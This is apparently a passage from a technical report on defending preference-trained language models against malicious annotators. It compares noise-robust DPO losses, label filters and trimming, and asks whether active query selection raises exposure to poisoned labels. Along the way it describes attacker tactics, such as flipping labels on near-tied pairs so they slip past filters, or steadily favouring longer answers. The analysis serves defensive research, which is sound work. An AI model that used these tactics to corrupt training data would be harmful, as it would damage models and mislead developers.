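With this method, the classifier reached 89 per cent accuracy using about a third of the 3,000 training images. A baseline that selected images at random stayed between 44 and 52 per cent, even with all 3,000. However, the experiment doesn't show that active selection resists false labels better than random selection, because the baseline had none of the method's other protections. Lin, Luley and Xiong also added artificial images to the training data, and their selector chose images that were unlike those already labelled, rather than uncertain ones.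 A fair test would give both selection rules the same checks, relabelling and artificial images.

The baseline's collapse is also hard to explain. If the labellers shared the work equally, only about 14 per cent of the aeroplane labels would have been wrong, which would not normally reduce a two-class classifier to chance accuracy.

The relabelling rule would need changes before developers could use it on preferences. When the two options in a pair are exactly tied, three honest people all choose the same one only a quarter of the time, so the program would discard three-quarters of the exact ties it rechecked. Recording the share of votes for each option would keep those pairs in the data. The accuracy check could also miss an attack on a narrow subject, and then the program would never collect the extra labels.

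## Do noise-robust losses limit the harm?

Repeated labels use up the labelling budget. Developers can also change the training loss, which requires no extra labels. Most losses designed for wrong labels assume random errors, but an attacker's errors are not random, and an active selector may concentrate them on near-tied comparisons.

### The shift from one flip

Let z be the predicted margin in favour of the response the annotator chose. Each loss gives the label a gradient weight w(z), the rate at which the loss falls as z rises. An honest label with margin m and its flipped version, with margin −m, push the model in opposite directions, so the flip shifts the gradient by w(m) + w(−m) in units of βx. For the log loss this sum is always 1, as shown earlier. The table assumes a noise rate ε of 10 per cent where a loss requires one.

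| Loss | Formula for one label | Gradient weight w(z) | Shift at a tie | Shift at a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −log σ(z) | σ(−z) | 1 | 1 |
| Label smoothing | −(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z) | σ(−z) − ε | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unbiased correction | [−(1 − ε) log σ(z) + ε log σ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε) | σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Sigmoid loss | σ(−z) | σ(z)σ(−z) | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Label smoothing, called conservative DPO when applied to DPO, mixes in a little of the loss for the opposite label. Its weight at m is σ(−m) − ε, so its weights at m and −m add up to 1 − 2ε.

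Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite label's loss instead. If random errors reverse a share ε of the labels, the subtracted terms cancel the effect of those errors on average, and the expected loss equals the log loss on honest labels. But the absolute values of the weights on the two losses add up to 1/(1 − 2ε), so each label, true or false, has more influence. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a flipped label pushes their model harder in the wrong direction.

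The sigmoid loss stays between 0 and 1, while the log loss has no upper limit. The sigmoid loss gives a label the same weight whether it agrees with the predicted margin m or contradicts it, so the shift from flipping the label is twice that weight, or 2σ(m)σ(−m). A label that contradicts a predicted margin of 3 has a weight of 0.95 under the log loss and 0.045 under the sigmoid loss.

### Smoothing and correction

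The shift in the gradient understates the difference between smoothing and correction, because the two losses also fit different margins. Suppose 85 of 100 votes on a pair favour response A. The log loss fits a probability of 0.85. With ε at 10 per cent, smoothing lowers this to 0.78 and the correction raises it to 0.94. Reversing one vote for A lowers the fitted margin by 0.08 under the log loss, 0.05 under smoothing and 0.20 under the correction. If the vote is 95 to 5, the correction requires a probability of 1.06, which is impossible, so the margin grows as long as training continues.

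Neither method changes which response wins the vote or removes a steady bias. In the earlier length example, smoothing reduces the bonus for 100 extra words from 0.20 to 0.16, and the correction raises it to 0.25. The smaller bonus is no real improvement, because smoothing shrinks honest preferences proportionally at least as much. It reduces a true margin of 3 to 1.8, so the bonus grows relative to the difference in quality.

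Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40 per cent of the labels flipped at random. The average reward was 0.99 with their loss, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with smoothing. Ordinary DPO on clean labels also scored 0.99. However, the test excluded the closest pairs, those whose true rewards differed by 0.1 or less.

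*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found smaller gains on other data. When 40 per cent of the labels were flipped at random, GPT-4 preferred a Mistral 7B model's summaries to the reference summaries 52.6 per cent of the time if the model was trained with the correction, and 49.6 per cent if it was trained with ordinary DPO. The correction depends on knowing the noise rate, which developers usually have to guess.

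The noise-robust loss also needs more data. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, the number of labels required grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the noise rate. This factor is about 1.6 at 10 per cent noise and 25 at 40 per cent, so the extra labels could cancel much of the saving from active selection.

### Bounded losses on near-ties

Bounded losses such as the sigmoid loss give less weight to labels that contradict a confident model. When the model predicts a tie, neither label contradicts a confident prediction, so these losses reduce the weight least on the pairs that uncertainty sampling prefers. The shift of 0.5 at a tie doesn't protect the model either, because an honest label on the same pair also has half its usual weight. The false label is therefore as strong as before relative to the honest labels around it.

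Under the log loss, evenly split honest labels pull the model towards predicting a tie. The sigmoid loss also removes this pull, because two opposing labels have equal weights at every margin and cancel out. If attackers raise one side's share to 55 per cent, the margin grows without limit unless labels on other pairs stop it or training ends.

Liang and colleagues therefore keep some of the log loss in their method, ROPO. It combines 1 part log loss with 14 parts sigmoid loss and scales the result so that the largest possible weight is 1. By their formula, a flip shifts the gradient by 2.0 at a tie and 0.56 at a margin of 3. The overall scale has little meaning, but a flip at a tie shifts the gradient about 3.5 times as much as one at a margin of 3.

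The mixture still exaggerates close votes. In the length example, setting the opposing gradients equal gives a bonus of 1.3, compared with 0.20 under the log loss. Honest margins also grow, but by a smaller factor, with a true margin of 1 becoming about 3.3. The bonus therefore rises from a fifth of that margin to two-fifths. This loss could worsen the harm from a steady bias on near-ties.

ROPO also filters the data by removing the 20 per cent of labels with the highest loss after a round of training. It replaces some of them with comparisons between an original response and a new one from the model, treating the new one as worse. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on summaries, flipped labels made up 60 per cent of the removed labels under ROPO's loss and about 34 per cent under DPO's.

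They explain the difference with a theorem about how accurate the model must be before the loss separates false labels from clean ones. If 30 per cent of labels are flipped and 60 per cent of annotators agree on each pair, DPO's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values. If annotators are evenly split, no accuracy is enough. The sigmoid part of ROPO tolerates errors of up to 50 points because its ideal prediction is 0 or 1, depending on which answer the majority prefers. But at a true margin of 0.1, attackers need less than 5 per cent of the workforce to reverse the majority. The loss would then favour the attackers' answer, and the filter would tend to remove honest labels.

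Random flips do not create that problem, and ROPO did well against them. The table gives Mistral 7B's win rates against an older OpenAI model, as judged by GPT-4, on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chatbot prompts and responses.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
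| Loss, filter and new comparisons | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Flipping 40 per cent of the labels lowered DPO's result, and the loss alone recovered a little under half of that drop. Adding the filter raised the recovery to about two-thirds. Without added flips, the loss alone did 1.4 points worse than DPO.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, set a stricter standard, called redescending, which requires a false label's influence to fall to zero as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong. They prove that DPO, label smoothing and the unbiased correction all fail to meet it. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the usual gradient by σ(z)^γ for a positive constant γ, apart from terms that do not depend on the false label. With γ = 1, the weight is the same as for the sigmoid loss.

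Hölder-DPO can also estimate the share of false labels and rank individual labels by how likely they are to be false, without a clean validation set. The estimate requires a correct model to give flipped labels a probability close to zero. At a margin of 3 that probability is 0.05, but at a tie it is 0.5, the same as for an honest label. Fujisawa and colleagues report that the method accurately found false labels in controlled datasets. Removing the labels it flagged in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data improved several training methods. Neither result shows that the method can find false labels on near-ties.

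### Filtering under active selection

Tests of robust losses rarely use active selection. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It tests a label filter on simulated robots, with queries chosen by ensemble disagreement. At each update, the filter computes the log loss of every label, reverses labels with a loss above 6.9, keeps those below a lower threshold and ignores the rest. A loss of 6.9 means the model gives the label a probability of 0.1 per cent.

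The lower threshold is

−ln ρ + ρ/2 + bs,

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels the program trusted at the last update, and s is the standard deviation of the losses. The factor b falls from 3 to 1, so the filter tolerates more disagreement early on. The threshold settled at 0.972 for a walking robot and 0.711 for a robot arm that presses a button. A false label on a predicted tie has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, so it passes both filters.

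The same thresholds remove many honest labels. At a threshold of 0.972, the filter rejects any label that contradicts a predicted margin of more than 0.5. If the true margin is 1 and the model predicts it correctly, the filter removes the 27 per cent of honest labels that go against the majority. Removing them makes the model overconfident. If early false labels have reversed the prediction, the filter removes the honest majority. Cheng and colleagues recognise that wrong selections accumulate, so they pretrain the reward model to reward unfamiliar behaviour, so that its first predictions are less arbitrary.

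Their comparison at a 30 per cent error rate includes two of the losses above. Mean absolute error is the sigmoid loss up to a constant factor, and they added each defence to PEBBLE, an existing method.

| Training method | Walker, reward | Quadruped, reward | Button press, success | Hammer, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE with log loss | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
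| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Smoothing barely helped. The bounded loss helped a lot on two of the four tasks, and RIME did best on all four, though results varied widely between runs. RIME also worked with labels from five students who had no robotics training and were wrong nearly 40 per cent of the time. In simulation, it failed at error rates of 40 to 45 per cent, even with ten times as many labels.

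These results show that filtering can work with an active selector when errors are random. The simulated teacher disagreed with the true ranking only by mistake, so a label that contradicted a good model was nearly always wrong. Real annotators also disagree because their preferences differ, and an attacker could give false labels only on pairs where they would pass the filter. Cheng and colleagues did not test the defences with random selection, so the table can't show how they affect the amplification factor.

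### Removing the pairs with the largest possible effect

Yang and colleagues designed Trim-K for deliberate attacks. It gives each pair an impact score, β‖x‖, the size of the gradient shift that flipping the label would cause in log-linear DPO. The score depends only on the two responses, so a flip cannot change it. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, without trying to identify false labels, and trains on the rest. K is an upper limit on the number of flips.

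Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but reduces the weight of the top K. Among these, the pair ranked r gets a weight of e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights fall. With K at 48,000 and τ at 20,000, the top pair has a weight of 0.09, a pair halfway down has 0.30, and the Kth has almost full weight.

For Trim-K, Yang and colleagues prove that the average gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

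B + Kδ/(N − K).

N is the number of pairs, and δ is the highest score that remains. B is the clean bias, the error from discarding honest information, which exists even without an attack. The other term bounds the effect of flips that survive the trimming. Dividing the total by the smallest curvature of the loss gives an upper bound on how far the model's weights can move, if training stays within a bounded region. Penalizing movement away from the starting weights increases the curvature but also the bias.

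The proof bounds the clean bias B by (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the K removed scores. This bound is larger than S/N, the most that K flips can shift the average gradient without any defence. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs have a score of 2 and the others 0.5. Without trimming, 100 flips can shift the gradient by 0.02. Trimming cuts this to about 0.005 but may add a clean bias of up to 0.025. Trimming is therefore worthwhile only if the model would have learned much the same from the removed pairs as from the others.

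Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), flipping 48,000 labels. The table shows how far each policy was from the one DPO learns from clean labels, measured by KL divergence over 100 candidate responses per prompt, where zero means no difference. In the targeted attack, they chose flips to push the model towards a policy opposite to the clean one.

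| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

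The unbiased correction was the best defence against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. It used the true noise rate of 30 per cent, at which each flip shifts the gradient by 2.5 units instead of 1. Trim-K almost eliminated the damage when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. The remaining 0.018 came from discarding those pairs, since trimming the same amount of clean data gave the same result. Trim-K removed only 42 per cent of the targeted flips and did worse than no defence against that attack. WDPO, a loss designed for changes in the user population, scored 0.103 against the targeted attack, better than any method in the table.

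A smaller test used the same kind of targeted attack and 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, including HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data). The distances here cover only two responses per prompt, so they cannot be compared with those above.

| Dataset | 5% flipped: DPO | 5%: DPO with penalty | 5%: Trim-K with penalty | 30% flipped: DPO | 30%: DPO with penalty | 30%: Trim-K with penalty |
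|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

With 30 per cent of labels flipped, nearly all of the benefit comes from the penalty rather than from trimming. With 5 per cent flipped, both defences move the policy farther from the clean one than the attack does. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues fixed the attack at 20 per cent and chose K by comparing policies with the clean one. In eight of nine runs without the penalty, Trim-K did best when it removed nothing. Real developers could not choose K this way, because they have no clean policy.

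### Paying for pairs and then discarding them

Trimming conflicts with active selection because pairs with large feature differences can be both the most informative and the most damaging. For pairs that differ in the same direction and have the same margin, Fisher information grows with the square of ‖x‖. Suppose 100 of 1,000 randomly selected pairs have feature differences three times as long as those of the rest. These 100 pairs provide half of the information, and removing them cuts the largest possible shift from one flip by two-thirds.

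If an active selector raises the number of long pairs to 500, removing 100 of them discards 18 per cent of the information. The other 400 have just as much influence, so the largest possible shift stays the same. To get the same protection as in the random sample, the developers would have to discard all 500 long pairs, which hold 90 per cent of the information.

The impact score can also miss influential pairs because it doesn't account for how many similar labels the dataset contains. In the earlier example with 90 pairs that differ in quality and 10 that differ in length, all 100 can have the same impact score, even though a label on a length pair has nine times the leverage of a label on a quality pair.

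As a compromise, developers can limit a label's leverage before buying it. The selector can compute the leverage in advance, because a new label on a pair with a D-optimal score of a has a leverage of a/(1 + a). Suppose a is 4, so the leverage is 0.8, and the developers want to cap it at 0.2. They could skip the pair until they have labels on similar ones, or buy five labels from different annotators, each with a leverage of 0.19. They could also buy one label, give it a weight of 1/16 in the loss, and raise the weight as they collect labels on similar pairs. Unlike trimming, the last two options keep some of the information from the pair.

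The cap has to be loose at first. With 50 features and no regulariser, the average leverage is 50/n, so no dataset of fewer than 250 labels can keep every label's leverage at or below 0.2. A strict cap would also delay learning about rare subjects, where the model most needs labels. Yang and colleagues did not test a cap of this kind, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The cap would do little against the length attack on ties, in which no single label has much effect.

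## How much labelling does active selection save, and what does it cost in robustness?

Repeated labels, random queries and discarded pairs all use up some of the labels that active selection saves. Developers still need fewer labels overall only if the saving is larger than these losses, and published savings range from five-sixths of the labels to none.

### Savings for reward models

Melo and colleagues measured the saving with real human labels. Their pool held about 93,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries that annotators had already judged, and the program revealed a pair's label when it selected that pair. They scored each model by the average log-likelihood (the negative of the log loss) it gave to the labels in a separate test set. BAL-PM needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection to reach the same score. On summaries of news articles, a kind of text missing from its training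 data, it needed 68 per cent fewer. The saving on Reddit posts stayed at 31 to 33 per cent when they replaced the underlying language model with ones ten and twenty times as large.

Much of this saving came from choosing varied prompts. The pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, and selecting by information gain alone filled roughly 30 per cent of each batch with repeats. This method did no better than random selection on the Reddit posts until Melo and colleagues added the bonus for unusual prompts. A pool with one pair per prompt would have less repetition to avoid, so the saving might be smaller. The experiments also used a separate set of 33,083 labelled pairs to decide when to stop training, which a developer with a small budget wouldn't have.

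The best evidence for a rule that favours near-ties comes from Zhao and Jun. They trained a linear reward model on features from a small frozen language model, requesting 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, their greedy rule produced more accurate models than random selection and four other rules. Its reward models also chose better responses from sets of eight, according to two larger reward models, although some confidence intervals included zero. Plain uncertainty sampling did much worse than random selection on their artificial pairs. Seeking small margins therefore worked more reliably when the rule also accounted for how uncertain each margin was.

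A better learner may have less to gain from active selection. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 queries per task, and scored each by the area under its learning curve. Active selection raised the score of an ensemble by 0.12. It raised the score of their own method, PreferenceEKF, by only 0.01, which could be due to chance. PreferenceEKF keeps a compact estimate of the reward model's weights and updates it after every label. Even with random queries, it scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with active ones, so replacing the ensemble with PreferenceEKF helped more than adding active selection to the ensemble.

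Of the three selection scores, only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five methods. But when Zhou and Biyik then trained policies on the learned rewards, all five methods gave similar results.

Active selection can improve a classifier on one measure and worsen it on another. One of Uy's classifiers separated gamma rays from background events in telescope data. With 120 correct labels, uncertainty sampling raised its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, by 1.1 percentage points. But when Uy allowed only 1 per cent of background events to pass as gamma rays, uncertainty sampling lowered the share of real gamma rays the classifier found by 3.2 points. Developers who need a reward model to catch rare harmful answers should therefore measure the saving in labels on that task, not on average accuracy.

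### Savings for fine-tuning

Rules that select for large gaps saved the most labelling. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tested each rule on about 60,000 prompts, choosing one pair of responses per prompt. A language model annotated each pair by scoring both responses. The study then trained the same 8-billion-parameter starting model on each dataset with DPO and tested the results on four general benchmarks. It also trained a separate reward model on the same pairs. The table gives the gains over the starting model, in percentage points.

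| Selection rule | Average gain on four general benchmarks | Gain on a reward-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax, which seeks uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling, which seeks large gaps | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB, which seeks large gaps | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Fixed pairing of a small and a large model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

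InfoMax did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. It led by 1.9 points on the reward-model benchmark, just short of the 2 points that *ActiveUltraFeedback* treats as significant. With either large-gap rule, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random pairs, hence the saving of five-sixths. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full original dataset, a saving of only a third.

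More than half of DeltaUCB's average gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers. Without that benchmark, the average gain is 6.7 points for DeltaUCB, 3.6 for random selection and 1.6 for InfoMax, so the order stays the same. Random selection did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternative training methods, than with DPO, though only on large datasets.

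Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, got a similar result by selecting prompts. They sampled several responses to each prompt and used an existing reward model to estimate the probability that one response in each pair would be preferred to the other. A prompt's score is the average squared distance of these probabilities from one half. "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because its answers are nearly all alike. Training on the top-scoring 10 per cent of UltraFeedback prompts worked better than training on all of them. But the method needs a reward model, so the labels used to train that model count towards the total.

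Oh and colleagues found that active selection did not consistently save labels in online DPO. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters and used AI judges to label the pairs. In one test, a strong reward model judged the answers of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Under both APL and random selection, the trained model beat its starting version 50 to 60 per cent of the time, with no meaningful difference between the two methods. Each round of queries and training took about 20 times as long with APL as with random selection.

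APL's clearest benefit was steadier training for Gemma-2B, the fragile small model. With a second judge, that model lost an average of 12.4 points on general benchmarks under random selection and 0.4 under APL.

APL and DeltaUCB both look for large gaps, but only DeltaUCB saved labels. This is probably partly because DeltaUCB could pair a weak model's answer with a strong one's, while APL had to choose between answers from a single model. Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's own answers are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. They tested only one active rule, so their result is little evidence about rules that seek near-ties.

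### Fewer labels, same attacker

A smaller dataset helps an attacker who has a fixed number of fake labels, but not one who controls a fixed share of the annotators. Suppose active selection cuts the budget from 1,500 labels to 500. In the earlier length example with tied pairs, the bonus for 100 extra words then rises from 0.04 to 0.12 if the attacker has 30 fake labels, but stays at 0.04 if the attacker controls 2 per cent of the annotators.

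If harm depends instead on the number of false labels, as Souly and colleagues found for training corpora, the smaller dataset is no worse against the first attacker and safer against the second.

| Attacker | If harm depends on the share of false labels | If harm depends on their number |
|---|---|---|
| Can supply 30 labels | Rises from 2% to 6% | Stays at 30 |
| Controls 2% of annotators | Stays at 2% | Falls from 30 to 10 |

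Developers have some control over which row applies. Suppose 150 accounts give ten labels each, and an attacker owns three of them. If the developers cut the total to 500 labels by recruiting only 50 accounts, a determined attacker may still get three accounts in and supply 30 labels. If they instead keep all 150 accounts and give each a third of the work, the attacker supplies about ten labels, but each annotator leaves a shorter record to check.

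Annotators' honest mistakes can also reduce the saving. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) found that entropy sampling collects more wrong labels than random selection when items go to annotators at random, because it picks harder items. Sending harder items to more accurate annotators made active selection the better method but did not help random selection. Active selection may therefore need accurate annotators to save labelling.

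### The break-even

If active selection needs n labels where random selection needs N, developers can collect an average of N/n votes per pair before the saving is gone. The table applies the published savings to a budget of 1,500 labels, but only as an illustration, because the savings come from different datasets and measures.

| Saving | Labels needed instead of 1,500 | Votes per pair that use up the saving | Share made up by 30 malicious labels |
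|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (BAL-PM, Reddit posts) | 1,005 | 1.5 | 3% |
| 68% (BAL-PM, news articles) | 480 | 3.1 | 6% |
| 83% (large-gap rules, fine-tuning) | 250 | 6 | 12% |

With a saving of 33 per cent, the developers could collect three votes on a quarter of the pairs, and with a saving of 68 per cent they could do so for every pair. The true break-even is somewhat higher, because repeated votes also correct some honest mistakes.

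Random queries use up less of the saving than repeats do, because each one still adds a new pair. Suppose an active label is worth three random ones, so that 500 active labels are worth 1,500 random ones. If 30 per cent of queries are random, 100 labels are worth 70 × 3 + 30 = 240 random ones, and the developers need 625 labels. That uses 125 of the 1,000 labels they had saved. If half the queries are random, they need 750. Under this assumption, a mixture always keeps some of the saving.

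If the developers choose 30 per cent of queries at random and also collect three votes on 30 per cent of the pairs, they need 625 × 1.6 = 1,000 labels, still a third fewer than with random selection. If an active label is worth only 1.5 random ones, as in BAL-PM's Reddit result, the same precautions bring the total to about 1,780, more than random selection needs. With these precautions, active selection needs fewer labels than random selection only if it would save more than 46 per cent without them. This threshold assumes that random selection would include no repeats. If the developers would repeat 30 per cent of the pairs anyway, active selection needs fewer labels whenever an active label is worth more than a random one.

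None of this fully removes the advantage of an attacker who can supply 30 labels. Those labels make up 3 per cent of a dataset of 1,000, and reducing their share to 2 per cent would take a dataset of 1,500, which would use up the entire saving from active selection. The developers would still get a better model for the money, since most of the 1,500 labels would be actively selected.

The break-even is different for an attacker who controls 5 per cent of annotators and lies only about near-ties. In the earlier exposure example, near-ties made up 15 per cent of random queries and 70 per cent of active ones. The attacker would supply about 11 malicious labels among 1,500 random ones and 17.5 among 500 active ones. Active selection would have to save 79 per cent of the labels to bring the number down to 11. In the table, only rules that avoid near-ties save that much. Making 30 per cent of the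 queries random barely changes the count, because the developers would then need 625 labels, about 17 of them malicious.

Computing costs also matter. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that each annotated pair costs $0.10 to $0.70, so avoiding 1,000 labels saves $100 to $700. *ActiveUltraFeedback*'s pipeline generates 30 responses per prompt to label one pair, so 10,000 labelled pairs require 300,000 responses. PreferenceEKF needs much less computation on its small control tasks, where active queries raised training time from 9.9 to 12.1 minutes.

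### What large gaps change

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tries to select pairs of responses that differ clearly in quality, which makes false labels easier to catch. But a malicious label on such a pair nearly always replaces a correct one, and it pushes the model towards mistakes that users would notice.

Repeated labels also work better on pairs with large gaps than on near-ties. Suppose 5 per cent of annotators always choose the worse response, and the honest annotators choose the better one 95 per cent of the time. About 10 per cent of single labels are then wrong, but only 2.7 per cent of three-vote majorities are. Developers who save five-sixths of their labels by choosing pairs with large gaps could buy three votes on each pair and still halve their labelling bill.

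Large-gap rules may also repair some early damage from malicious labels that entropy sampling would not. If those labels have taught the model to overrate long answers, DeltaUCB can select pairs with large predicted margins, which entropy sampling skips, and honest annotators can correct the model whenever the long answer is worse. This depends on the pool containing such pairs, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* did not test malicious labels.

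False labels on near-ties may still do harm, even if a selection method tends to avoid those pairs. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, so prompts with closely matched responses produce only small updates. But this limit applies to the average gradient over a prompt's pairs, which is small on near-ties because opposing labels cancel out. An attacker who always favours the same feature prevents some of that cancellation.

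The fixed pairing in the table of benchmark results uses no annotators, so none can corrupt its labels. It always pairs an answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model with one from a 32-billion-parameter model and assumes the larger model's answer is better. This method gave the best fine-tuning result with DPO, but its fine-tuning results fell sharply with IPO and SimPO, and it did much worse than random selection on the reward-model benchmark.

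### Choosing a rule

Random selection makes sense when labels are cheap, or when a capable model generates its own responses, as in the tests by Oh and colleagues. It is also safer when active selection is expected to save about a third of the labelling and developers would have to spend that saving on precautions. The case for random selection is stronger if an attacker has a fixed number of fake labels, because the larger dataset it requires dilutes them.

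Fully active selection suits cases where labels are expensive and come from a small group that the developers know and trust, such as doctors who judge medical answers. For a reward model, the evidence favours scores that combine uncertainty about the model with prompt variety, or Zhao and Jun's combination of interval width and margin. For fine-tuning with DPO, it favours pairs with large gaps, if the pool contains responses of very different quality. The case for plain entropy sampling is weakest because it is the most exposed to near-ties and its savings are unreliable.

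On an open platform with some unknown annotators, a mixture of random and active queries is usually the better choice if active selection would save about half the labels or more. Developers can start with mostly random queries, while each label has the most influence, and add active ones as the dataset grows. To roughly test the saving, they can train one model on the random labels and another on an equal number of active ones, then compare the two on trusted test pairs. If the active labels give no clear advantage, there is little reason to accept the extra computation or the extra exposure to malicious labels.
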